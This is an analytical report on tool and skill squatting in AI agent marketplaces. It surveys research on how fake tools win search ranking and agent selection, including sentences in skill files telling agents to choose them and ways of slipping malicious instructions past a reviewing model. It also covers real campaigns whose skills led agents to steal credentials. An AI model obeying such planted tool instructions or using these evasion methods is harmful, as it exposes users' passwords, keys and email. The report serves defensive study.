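An agent looks for a tool only when a task requires one, so an agent that needs to scan code will never choose a fake invoice reader. A squatter who wants a large share of all agents' tool calls therefore has to publish fakes in many capability categories (the kinds of task for which agents seek tools). Agents choose the fakes because they judge a tool mainly by its name and description, which the publisher writes.

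### From thousands of tools to one

A model cannot carefully compare every tool in a large catalogue. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude models get worse at picking the right tool once they have more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Claude can instead search a catalogue of up to 10,000 tools and get back five matches by default. It then reads their full definitions and calls one. Engineers call the search step top-k retrieval, where k is the number of results.

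Some searches match words in the tools' names and descriptions. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A request and a description on the same subject have similar embeddings. Anthropic's built-in search matches words or text patterns, but developers can replace it with one that uses embeddings.

Suppose an agent searches 5,000 tools for one that can read an invoice. The model can consider Norvale's invoice reader only if it is among the five results the search returns. A fake must also appear in those results. Anthropic advises developers to put common keywords in their tool descriptions, and a squatter can do the same to help a fake appear.

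Anthropic's search covers only tools that a developer has already supplied to the agent. People and some agents find new tools to install through the marketplaces' own search. A fake from a marketplace may therefore have to be selected in both searches, first to be installed and then to be used.

Models are biased when they choose a tool from search results. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested how models choose among interchangeable tools and found that they favoured particular tools and positions in the list. Larger models were less biased. Rewording the instructions changed which tools the models favoured but did not remove the bias.

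### Most malicious skills lose the search

Many experiments give the agent a malicious skill and measure whether the agent obeys it. *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) instead added one skill with a harmful script to a pool of 2,000 honest skills. An attack counted as a success only if the search ranked that skill first and the agent then ran the script.

The competition cut the success of existing attacks by 87–97%. The search always ranked the honest version of a skill first, but ranked the malicious version first only about 11% of the time. Najjar and colleagues' method, which rewrites the skill's text to suit both the search and the agent, more than doubled that share. Their test is strict, because an agent that reads five results might also choose the second or third.

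They wrote a separate malicious skill for each of eight groups of related tasks, such as office documents, scientific research and security. They argue that a skill aimed at every task would be irrelevant to most of them or make the attack easy to notice. A squatter would publish several specialised fakes for the same reason.

Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) got much higher success rates in *MetaCascade*. They copied existing skills, rewrote only the metadata, and counted a success when the search returned the copy and the agent chose it. Across four skill collections and two agents, the copies succeeded in 74.24% of cases on average, and in 63.33% with defences in place. For skills from ClawHub, the rate was 67–70% without defences and about 38% with the most effective defence, a scanner for risky skills.

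Wen and colleagues did not study what happens after the agent chooses the copy, so their text contained no harmful instruction. That probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The description of a fake MCP tool can also omit harmful instructions, because the harmful behaviour can be in the server's code. A search of only names and descriptions would miss that behaviour, so the attacker could write the description solely to get the agent to choose the tool.

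### ToolFlood: crowding out the honest tools

A squatter can also try to take every place in the search results, leaving the model no honest tool to choose. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) tests this attack on searches that use embeddings. The attacker in its threat model can publish up to hundreds of tools and write their names and descriptions, but cannot see the search system, its results or the honest tools. The targets are open catalogues such as the official MCP Registry, Smithery and MCP.so. The main analysis excludes vetted company catalogues.

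The attacker decides which kinds of request to capture, then uses a language model to draft thousands of tool names and descriptions on those subjects. From these, the attacker uses a selection program to pick a small set that together lies close to as many of the requests as possible. The program measures closeness with a substitute embedding model because the attacker has no access to the real one. The attack fully succeeds when fakes fill all k results of a search, which happens when the attacker's k-th closest tool is closer to the request than the nearest honest tool.

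Jawad and Brunel used two research catalogues, MetaTool (199 tools) and ToolBench (11,759 tools). For each catalogue they defined ten tasks, such as checking email addresses or planning routes, and wrote 150 requests per task. They built the attack from 100 of each task's requests and tested it on the other 50. The search returned five tools, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini chose among them. The fakes had no working code, so the experiment measured only whether the agents called them.

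On ToolBench, an average of 145 fakes, or about 1.2% of the catalogue, filled all five places for 91% of the test requests. The agents called a fake in 94.6–96.1% of cases, depending on the model. On MetaTool, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, but it needed 171 fakes, which nearly doubled the catalogue. Volume alone achieved little on ToolBench, where 200 fakes written without particular requests in mind received at most 1% of the calls.

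These averages are per task. Each task had its own requests and its own set of fakes, so 145 fakes captured a single task, such as email checking or route planning. If the sets didn't overlap, capturing all ten tasks would take about 1,450 fakes.

Jawad and Brunel assume that open catalogues don't limit the number of tools. But the official MCP Registry has a default limit of ten publications a day, so one account would need 15 days to publish 145 entries. An attacker might need fewer entries, because one MCP server can offer several tools.

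Smaller sets of fakes also worked, but the paper reports different success rates for them. With 30 fakes per task and GPT-4o-mini choosing the tool, the success rate was 93% in one comparison. The task-by-task results for the same number of fakes average 79%, ranging from 62% for route planning to 100% for text messaging.

Jawad and Brunel then tested six defences against 100 fakes on ToolBench, with GPT-4o making the choice.

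| Defence | How it works | Agent called a fake | Fakes filled all five places |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Prompt-injection filter | Removes descriptions that appear to contain hidden instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Mixed search | Combines word matching with embeddings | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Duplicate removal | Drops near-copies of higher-ranked tools | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Diversity ranking | Favours results that differ from one another | 74.6% | 40.2% |
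| Reputation ranking | Lowers tools from less trusted publishers | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| Publisher cap | Allows each publisher two of the five places | 41.4% | 0.0% |

The filter had no effect because the descriptions contained no hidden instructions. They were ordinary descriptions of tools that did not work. GPT-4o sometimes declined to call any tool, so the fakes could fill all the places more often than the agent called one of them.

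The two most effective defences depend on generous assumptions. The reputation test gave every honest tool a perfect score and the attacker a low one. In a real catalogue, a new honest publisher would also start with little reputation. The publisher cap worked because all the fakes came from a single account. With a cap of two places per publisher, an attacker with three accounts could fill all five places again. Jawad and Brunel accept that a cap helps only if publisher identities are hard to fake.

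The experiment did not use a live registry, and its test requests came from the same ten tasks as the requests used to build the attack. It also did not test search by word matching alone, like the search built into Claude.

### What a few words in a skill file can change

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) studied attacks that change only a skill's main text file, SKILL.md. They downloaded 100 popular skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompt. They tested separately whether altered text could improve a skill's search rank, lead an agent to choose it, and get a malicious skill past the marketplace's review.

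The search test added a short string of words, which did not have to make sense to a human reader, to the end of each file. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered version scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%.

The top-ten figure is less impressive than it looks. Each altered skill competed with only 20 others from its category, so a random ranking would put it in the top ten about half the time. The attack also worked less well when Saha and colleagues prepared the words on a different embedding model. In that test, the version of the attack that needs no access to the model's internals got only about 50% of the altered skills into the top ten, roughly the same as chance.

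ClawHub's ranking also takes popularity into account. Saha and colleagues imitated it with a score that adds word match, embedding match and 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). The logarithm makes early downloads count most, so ten downloads add more than a third as much to the score as 579 do. When they gave the altered skill 579 downloads, the average in a sample of ClawHub skills, it beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases.

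They also used the 50 newest skills on ClawHub to simulate newly published skills with no downloads. The altered versions won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the competing skills had downloads by then. Popularity therefore gives established tools some protection, but very little in a category where every tool is new.

In the selection test, an agent chose between an original skill and a copy with one extra sentence in its description. The sentence claimed that the skill was the best available, told the agent to choose it, called it well maintained, or called it secure. Four models made 2,000 choices each and picked the altered copy 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. All four kinds of sentence worked, and the first two worked best.

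The extra sentence may not account for the whole effect. Saha and colleagues describe it as the only difference between the two skills, but in their printed examples the altered copy also has "-pro" added to its name. In the one complete scenario they print, the altered copy is also listed first, and *BiasBusters* found that position can affect a model's choice. The test offered only two candidates, so the 77.6% figure doesn't estimate how often a model would choose a fake over several genuine tools.

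To test the review process, Saha and colleagues built a local copy of a ClawHub-style review system, with fixed rules, a language model and a malware scanner. They then created 94 malicious versions of 47 skills that had passed all three checks. The system flagged every version whose harmful instruction was in plain language, but labelled only 68.2% of these malicious. It labelled the rest suspicious, and ClawHub's policy leaves suspicious skills available with a warning.

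Disguising the harmful instructions made the review much less effective. Of the skills that put the instruction in harmless-sounding language, 73.9% avoided a blocking verdict, as did 66.3% of those that split it into a checklist of routine steps. Trying to persuade the reviewing model to approve a skill had little effect, and 36.5% of those skills avoided a blocking verdict.

The largest gap arose because the reviewing model received only the first 10,000 characters of a long file. The system blocked none of the skills whose instructions came after that point. Reviewing the whole file, in pieces if necessary, would fix this. A marketplace could also hold back suspicious skills until someone has checked them.

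Saha and colleagues ran the three tests separately, so multiplying their percentages would not give a sound estimate of how often one malicious skill would pass all three. A change that helps a skill in one test might hurt it in another. For example, a string of odd words that improves its search rank might alert a reviewer.

### Two servers with the same tool name

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) connected a client to an honest payment server and an attacker's server. The client chose between them by fixed rules, not with a language model. The paper therefore supports a narrower claim than the blog post *MCP tool spoofing succeeds 100% of the time*. The blogger, nasuy, reported that an AI had to choose between a real and a fake server that offered a tool under the same name.

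| Rule for choosing | Condition | Calls to the wrong server, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | Honest server listed first | 0 |
| First in the list | Attacker's server listed first | 100 |
| Best match with the task | Honest description has words that suggest trust | 0 |
| Best match with the task | Attacker's description has those words | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 |

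The 100% result therefore holds only when the list order or the descriptions favour the attacker. A fixed rule repeated 100 times under the same conditions gives the same answer each time, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. The test shows that a client can confuse two tools with the same name, but it does not measure how often agents do so in practice.

At least one real product has behaved as the first rule describes. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When two connected servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor called the tool from the server listed first in the user's configuration file, even if the model had chosen the other.

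A better model would not fix this, because the mistake happens after the model has chosen a tool. The client has to keep each tool tied to its server and send the call there. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest using signatures or certificates to bind a tool's identity to its provider, but leave the design to future work.

The confusion affects only users who have connected both servers. A registry squatter who invents a new tool, such as the fake Invoice Auditor described earlier, doesn't need this confusion.

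### What ten fakes gain and risk

A squatter can get more calls by publishing fakes in many categories than by perfecting one fake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, spread evenly over ten categories, and that a fake gets 20% of the calls in its category. One fake then gets 200 calls a day, and ten fakes, one per category, get 2,000. A single fake that got every call in its category would get only 1,000.

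Spreading fakes across categories also seems to protect the squatter against removal. If each of ten fakes independently has a 50% chance of being removed, the chance that moderators remove all ten is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so there is a 99.9% chance that at least one remains. On average, five remain and continue to receive 1,000 calls a day.

However, the fakes' chances of survival are not independent if the same account published all ten and moderators who discover one remove everything from that account. Any fake then survives only if moderators discover none of the ten, which has a probability of about 0.1%. A single fake would have had a 50% chance of surviving, so publishing ten makes complete removal almost certain.

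Real moderators may not always check a publisher's other tools after finding a fake. If they do so with probability f, the chance that at least one of the ten fakes survives is 1/1,024 + (1 − f) × 1,022/1,024. This is about 10% when f is 0.9 and exactly 50%, the same as for a single fake, when f is 0.5. In this simple model, publishing ten fakes instead of one improves the odds that at least one survives only if moderators check the publisher's other tools less than half the time.

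The squatter may not need the fakes to last long, though. Until one is discovered, ten fakes collect ten times as many calls as one, and a single call can be enough to steal a password. The squatter can also use separate accounts, which makes the link between the fakes harder to see but may not remove it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found groups of malicious skills that shared live infrastructure although they appeared to come from unrelated authors.

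That study also comes closest to describing multi-category squatting directly, because it found one actor using the same malware installer in several skills with different cover stories. *Technical Report* (2026) found malicious skills in different categories and one party that had made more than 40 on a single pattern, but it does not specify whether that party's skills covered several categories. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a single actor accounted for 54.1% of the observed malicious activity, which is evidence of mass publication but not of a spread across categories.

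The other support is indirect. Najjar and colleagues' argument for specialised skills implies that a squatter needs a different fake for each group of tasks, but they did not study one publisher running all eight. ToolFlood measures the effect of many fakes within one task. Narajala and colleagues say that squatting could lead to malicious tools being promoted in search, but their rogue administrator registers only one fake, the code scanner. None of these studies documents an insider who registered fakes across several categories.

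## What has happened in real marketplaces?

Criminals have repeatedly published fake tools in public marketplaces since September 2025, mostly from accounts that anyone could have opened. At least one campaign spread its fakes across many capability categories. Security firms have confirmed malicious code in hundreds of listings, but they have rarely identified a victim. Most of their figures are downloads or installs, which can include repeat installs, automated copying and copies that nobody ran.

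### An email server that copied every message

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark keeps the code for its own MCP server on GitHub. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the fake, a developer copied this code and published it on npm under the same name. The developer needed only an npm account, because npm gives an unused name to whoever publishes under it first.

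The early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

The Postmark-MCP package seems to have turned malicious within days of its publication, although Koi presents the case as a warning that a tool can behave well for months first. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later. On these dates, the fifteen clean versions that Koi counted cover only two days. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public record of the malware, dates from 26 September.

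Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gave a total of 1,643. Both can be right, since the package was on npm for less than about two weeks. Koi estimated that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. This estimate, which Koi calls a guess, treats each active download as a separate organisation, although one company can download a package many times and automated systems routinely fetch new npm packages. The code certainly stole email, but Koi names no organisation that lost any.

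The developer deleted the package after Koi asked about it. That stopped new downloads but left the installed copies running.

Another npm package used a similar trick in June 2026. Its name, mcp-server-github, closely resembles that of the official server for GitHub, @modelcontextprotocol/server-github. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) records that the fake sent out details of the user's computer during installation, before any agent could call it.

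### ClawHavoc: one campaign, many categories

The skill marketplace ClawHub provides the clearest example of fakes in many categories. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

| Category | Malicious skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and trackers | 111 |
| YouTube utilities | 57 |
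| Finance and social media | 51 |
| Bots for the betting site Polymarket | 34 |
| Misspellings of ClawHub's own name | 29 |
| Automatic updaters | 28 |
| Google Workspace | 17 |
| Ethereum fee trackers | 15 |
| Searches for lost bitcoin | 3 |

Koi's category figures add up to 345, slightly more than its total, so they are approximate. Within most categories, the attackers published the same skill dozens of times, each time with a different random ending on its name. They may have meant the copies to crowd search results, as in the ToolFlood experiment, or to outlast removals.

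The skills themselves contained little harmful code. The malware was a helper program, listed in their instructions as something the user had to install first. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, a commercial product that takes saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version could record keystrokes.

The attackers could publish on ClawHub without defeating its login. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* explains that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish at the time. By 5 February, researchers had traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Banning that account and removing its packages would have eliminated 57% of the total.

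OpenSourceMalware, which also investigated the campaign, found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Koi's count is lower than the 1,184 that other researchers had reported eleven days earlier, probably because the two groups counted duplicates, versions or deleted skills differently.

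It is harder to say how long each fake lasted. On 3 February, ClawHub removed one that posed as its own command-line program, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found a variant still available, with nearly 100 installs. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later reported that ClawHub had removed the skills used in these early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

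Koi gives no install or victim counts. VPN Central mentions thousands of downloads, but ClawHub's download counts from this period are poor evidence. Anyone could increase them without logging in, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how researchers used this flaw to move their own skill to first place.

Silverfort used a deliberately low-impact skill to demonstrate the flaw, which ClawHub has since fixed. Other people's machines ran the skill about 3,900 times in six days. This is a better measure of reach than any available for ClawHavoc because it counts runs rather than downloads.

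### Official names on unofficial plugins

ClawHub also lists plugins, which are packages of code that extend an agent. Many plugin names begin with a scope, such as @openclaw/, which is meant to identify the publisher as a namespace does. In June 2026 the security firm Manifold Security found 23 plugins with the scopes @openclaw/ or @clawhub/ that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) gives the example of @openclaw/security-gate, which a user could easily mistake for an official security tool. According to HEAL Security, several of the plugins could make payments or run commands on the user's computer.

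ClawHub's documentation already required a plugin's scope to match its owner. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that the marketplace had not applied this rule to every existing plugin. A registry that adopts such a rule therefore has to check old entries as well as new ones.

Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code. Some publishers may have used the scope only to show that their plugins worked with OpenClaw. Underhill does not report install numbers or publication dates, so it is unclear how many people the names misled or for how long.

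Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins by 19 June. ClawHub also added a formal dispute process, which helps only if somebody notices a misleading name. Under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, anyone who believes a name misrepresents its owner can ask staff to review it, and staff can then hide, rename or transfer it.

### Copied skills that turned malicious after six days

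The largest install figure comes from skills.sh, a public skill registry that the software company Vercel runs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the code and genuine skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and put the copy on GitHub under an organisation name that resembled Paperclip's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates the GitHub organisation and copies Paperclip's code |
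| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the copy |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious instructions to the skills |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report |

The skills were clean for their first six days on the marketplace and then malicious for about three weeks. The listings kept the same names throughout, so any trust they had gained carried over to the malicious files.

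By the end, the listings showed a combined total of more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of people and that it does not know how many victims there were. Several of the skills had install counts near 300,000. If users usually installed the whole set together, there were roughly 300,000 installations of the set, some of them repeats by the same user or automated system.

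An install did not necessarily lead to theft either. The harmful instructions were in a separate setup guide, which the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent that followed the guide ran a program that searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attacker. Zenity Labs observed this when it ran the skills in its own test environment, but it identifies no outside victim.

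Some press coverage dropped these distinctions. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* pairs the word "victims" with the 1.7 million figure. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* is more careful, and points out that Zenity sells security for agents. Several other firms that discovered these cases also sell it, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise large numbers.

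The same attacker also published two Python packages on PyPI in July. Other researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second in under one, while the skills stayed on skills.sh for weeks. Both packages contained a credential-stealing program that a scanner could find in the code. The skills instead had a secondary file with written instructions to download such a program. PyPI's longer-established community of researchers who check new packages may also account for some of the difference.

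A press release by Zenity (2026) describes a malicious skill that gained more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. This seems to be a separate case from the Paperclip copies, since those were on skills.sh for only four weeks. The release doesn't name the skill or its registry.

### ESET's count of malicious skills

The antivirus company ESET (2026) scanned 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026. It classed 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious. Paubox reports that the number of malicious skills grew fivefold in that period, from about 600. But the number of skills ESET had scanned grew fifteenfold, from 60,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

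ESET's figures suggest that malicious skills are common enough to be a practical problem. They are weaker evidence of squatting, because a skill can be malicious without deceiving the person who installs it. Some of the skills used hacking tools such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, and a criminal might install such a skill knowing what it does. The figures also don't show who published the skills or how many people installed them.

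### Fake servers that spread through GitHub

Attackers can also reach users without publishing in a registry. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers advertised as tools for checking a user's reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Users found them on GitHub, copied the code and connected it to an agent themselves. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the malware started as soon as the agent launched the server, before any tool call, so a prompt asking the user to approve each call would have come too late, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026).

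The attackers made their projects look popular with what appeared to be more than 1,200 fake accounts. One of their projects came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro tried. When Apiiro reported the attackers, they had 36 projects online, most of which were not MCP servers, and GitHub had removed 17 of the projects by 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

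This case has the most direct evidence of money reaching attackers. One part of the malware replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' 23 addresses, which had received about $49,900 since February. That total covers the whole operation, so the two MCP servers may account for little of it. It is also a total of money received, not of confirmed losses. Apiiro published no victim count.

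No registry handled these servers, so stronger registry logins, reserved names and package scanning would not have stopped them. A company could still have blocked them by letting its agents run only approved servers.

Other fakes started on GitHub and then reached marketplaces. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a copy of a genuine MCP server for Oura ring health data, with malware added to the download. The attackers submitted the copy to marketplaces, including MCP Market. Straiker writes that the attack exposed thousands of developers but gives no install figures.

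Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) described a much larger operation that spread the same malware through more than 800 fake skills and MCP servers on GitHub, aimed at users of Gmail, WhatsApp, Databricks, Docker and many other products. Island found more than 600 listings for these fakes in marketplaces such as LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted each listing or the marketplace had copied it from GitHub automatically. Checking publishers' identities at login wouldn't stop automatically copied listings, because the attacker never logs in to the marketplace.

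Island also measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the roughly 7,600 projects in the wider operation, which had long targeted developers in general. These downloads are not installs of the fake skills and servers.

To see whether agents would find the fakes, Island asked three AI products for tools without giving them a link. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious server for Walmart data. Claude Code recommended a genuine skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, Claude Code detected the suspicious files and refused to recommend the fake. These were researchers' tests with a few prompts, so they show that agents can make this mistake but not how often they do.

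### The cases by route

| Route | Malicious cases | Flaws with no known malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Open self-service publication | postmark-mcp, mcp-server-github, ClawHavoc, the Paperclip copies, the Oura copy | |
| Stolen account | Possibly MemTensor | |
| Flaw in a platform's checks | | ClawHub's scopes, ClawHub's download counter, Smithery |
| Insider at the registry | | |
| GitHub, with no registry involved | Apiiro's two fake servers | |

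The table leaves out the listings that Island found, because their route is unknown, and ESET's skills, because ESET's figures cover many unrelated publishers.

MemTensor makes memory software for AI agents. In September 2026 attackers compromised two of its genuine packages, a plugin for OpenClaw on npm and a Python package on PyPI, and made them install programs that steal developers' secrets (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*). The attackers could have used a stolen account or publish token, or they could have taken over MemTensor's release system.

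In most of the malicious cases, attackers published their tools through the marketplace's self-service process, so a squatter in an open marketplace often doesn't need to steal an account or exploit a flaw. Stricter login checks alone would have done little to stop ClawHavoc, because its publishers used accounts that met ClawHub's rules.

The empty insider row is much weaker evidence. Security firms found most of these cases by scanning public catalogues and code, but they cannot scan a company's private registry without permission. A company that catches a dishonest administrator also has little reason to announce it. No public case matches the rogue administrator that Narajala and colleagues describe, but that would probably be true even if such attacks happened fairly often.

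Some insider cases could also be in the wrong row. If an employee of a public marketplace published a fake through an ordinary account, or approved an accomplice's, the listing and its publisher would look normal to outside researchers. They would need the marketplace's internal records to identify the insider's role.

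## Why does a squatted tool persist, and what does removing it take?

A squatted tool persists because deleting its registry entry undoes only part of the attack. The attacker may still be able to publish, and other catalogues may have copied the entry. Users keep the copies they installed, along with any settings the tool changed. Each of these has to be cleaned up separately, often by different people.

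| What remains | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| The right to publish | Registry staff, or the real owner of a stolen account |
| Copies of the entry | Each aggregator |
| Installed copies and changed settings | Each user, or the company that manages the user's machine |
| Access policies and credentials | The company that granted them |
| Altered work | Whoever owns the code, records or payments |

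### How the official registry deletes an entry

Under the MCP Registry moderation policy, staff remove an entry by changing its status to "deleted". They do this for malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. The rest of the entry usually stays readable through the registry's API, and staff erase or overwrite it only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful. Investigators can therefore still see where a fake tool pointed, but software that ignores the status field can also still read the attacker's address.

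The registry cannot force other catalogues to remove a server it has deleted. The MCP Registry guide for aggregators recommends keeping each server's status up to date, but says only that aggregators "may prefer to remove" deleted servers.

In 2025, a member of the team behind NuGet.org and the VS Marketplace, two older software registries, warned in the design discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers* that the registry and its downstream catalogues would share responsibility for removals, so a slow catalogue could delay an urgent removal. They also asked for a log of deletions that catalogues could follow without downloading the whole list each time.

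A maintainer confirmed this reading, saying that because the registry doesn't host code, removing malicious code is the job of npm, PyPI and the other package stores. The maintainer accepted that the registry probably also needed a central way to handle removals, but the project had no long-term resources to run one.

Relying on package stores to remove squatted tools works for tools that have a package. Once npm deletes the package, an outdated catalogue entry leads only to a failed installation. A remote server has no package to delete, so an outdated entry still leads users to the attacker's machine.

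The registry's software now provides part of what the NuGet.org team member asked for. An aggregator can request everything that has changed since a given time, including deletions. The ordinary list omits deleted servers, so an aggregator that reads only that list and only adds new entries will keep a deleted entry indefinitely.

It is less clear whether publishers can delete their own entries. A July 2026 copy of the MCP Registry FAQ says they cannot, but the project's publishing program has a command for it. The FAQ may be out of date.

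### A deletion that takes a week to arrive

Suppose registry staff delete the fake Invoice Auditor from the earlier examples at 9:00 on a Monday. A marketplace copies the registry at ten minutes to every hour, and a company's agent software refreshes its catalogue from that marketplace once a week.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Registry staff mark the entry as deleted |
| Monday 9:30 | The company's software refreshes and still finds the tool |
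| Monday 9:50 | The marketplace learns of the deletion and drops the tool |
| Next Monday 9:30 | The company's software refreshes again and drops the tool |

With these intervals, the longest possible delay is an hour plus seven days, or 169 hours. If staff delete entries at random times, the average delay is half an hour plus three and a half days, or 84.5 hours. Having the marketplace check every minute would save only about half an hour on average. If the company's software refreshed daily instead, the average would fall to 12.5 hours.

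This calculation assumes that both the marketplace and the company's software act on the deletion. It also covers only the catalogue, which people use to find new tools. An agent that is already connected to the Invoice Auditor can keep calling it after every catalogue has removed the listing.

### Copies that outlive a takedown

ClawHub had a similar problem within its own project. In February 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reported that OpenClaw's official GitHub repository of skills was effectively a backup of the marketplace. When staff removed a malicious skill from ClawHub, they left it in the repository, which many people copied for their own use. OpenSourceMalware had raised this with the OpenClaw team several times.

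Copies of the fake Paperclip skills also remained after the skills were removed from skills.sh. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) notes that the attacker had put an identical installation file in seven places, so removing one left the others available. Aggregators and users had their own copies too. A skill is a folder of ordinary files, and the skill format has no mechanism for notifying people who hold copies that the marketplace has withdrawn the original.

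The best measurement of this problem comes from Go, a programming language whose packages are called modules. Go's tools normally download modules through a proxy, which keeps its own copies so that developers can rebuild old programs exactly. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied a campaign in which attackers republished legitimate modules with malware added, and found 2,289 malicious versions in the proxy's index. The GitHub source for 74 of these had disappeared by June 2025, but the proxy still supplied all 74 in July.

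Bae and Yagemann also give a larger figure, that at least 99.4% of the 1,586 versions whose source had disappeared from GitHub by August remained available through the proxy. This is weaker evidence because the proxy downloads took place in July, when some of that source may still have been online.

Go's figures show that removing the original can leave every copy in place, but they don't give a rate for MCP catalogues, which copy descriptions rather than code. The Go team dealt with 1,377 of the versions after Bae and Yagemann reported the campaign, so those who run a store of copies can act once someone tells them.

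Mirrors of PyPI, which hold copies of its Python packages, have the same weakness. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages in the major mirrors. The Aliyun and Huawei mirrors had only a few, which suggests that the problem depends on how each mirror handles deletions. The Tsinghua and Tencent mirrors removed their malicious packages after the researchers notified them.

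### How long removal takes

Registries often act quickly on a report, but the report may come late. The platforms took 12 hours to respond to a report of the Paperclip copies, after three weeks of malicious activity, so instant removal would have shortened the attack by only about 2%.

Some malicious packages have lasted much longer. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

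*Do Not Mention This to the User* provides the broadest figures for skills. It reported 157 malicious skills to two registries after they had gone undetected for about three months. The registries had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted their paper, and later removed or de-indexed the rest. Both registries mainly index skills stored on GitHub, so de-indexing a skill hides the listing but may leave the files online.

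These times cover only fake tools that somebody eventually caught. The average for all fakes, including those nobody has found, could be much longer.

### Names that somebody else can take over

Deleting a tool can give an attacker a chance to register its name if the registry later lets another publisher use it. Some skill registries reserve a deleted name for a fixed period and then release it, so an attacker can look up the period and register the name when it ends.

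Reusing a deleted tool's name is dangerous because some software still has that name on record. Many clients keep a lockfile, a list of installed tools and their versions used to reinstall the same set later. Suppose an honest developer deletes a skill called "invoice-helper" and the registry releases the name after 90 days. On day 91, a stranger registers it and publishes malware as version 1.2.0, the version listed in a company's lockfile. When the company sets up a new laptop, the client requests invoice-helper 1.2.0 and installs the stranger's files.

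A content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, would prevent this because any change to the file produces a different hash. If the lockfile recorded the original skill's hash, the client would detect the mismatch and refuse the new files. But lockfiles for skills often record only the name and version, even when the registry has calculated the hashes.

A hash does not help if the original was malicious, because it makes the client reinstall the same malware from any surviving copy. Clients also need a list of versions to refuse.

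A registry can prevent reuse of a deleted name by never releasing it. npm often replaces malware with an empty placeholder that it controls. Such names stay attractive to attackers because language models recommend them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that models still suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before npm or PyPI removed it. npm held 13 of them with placeholders.

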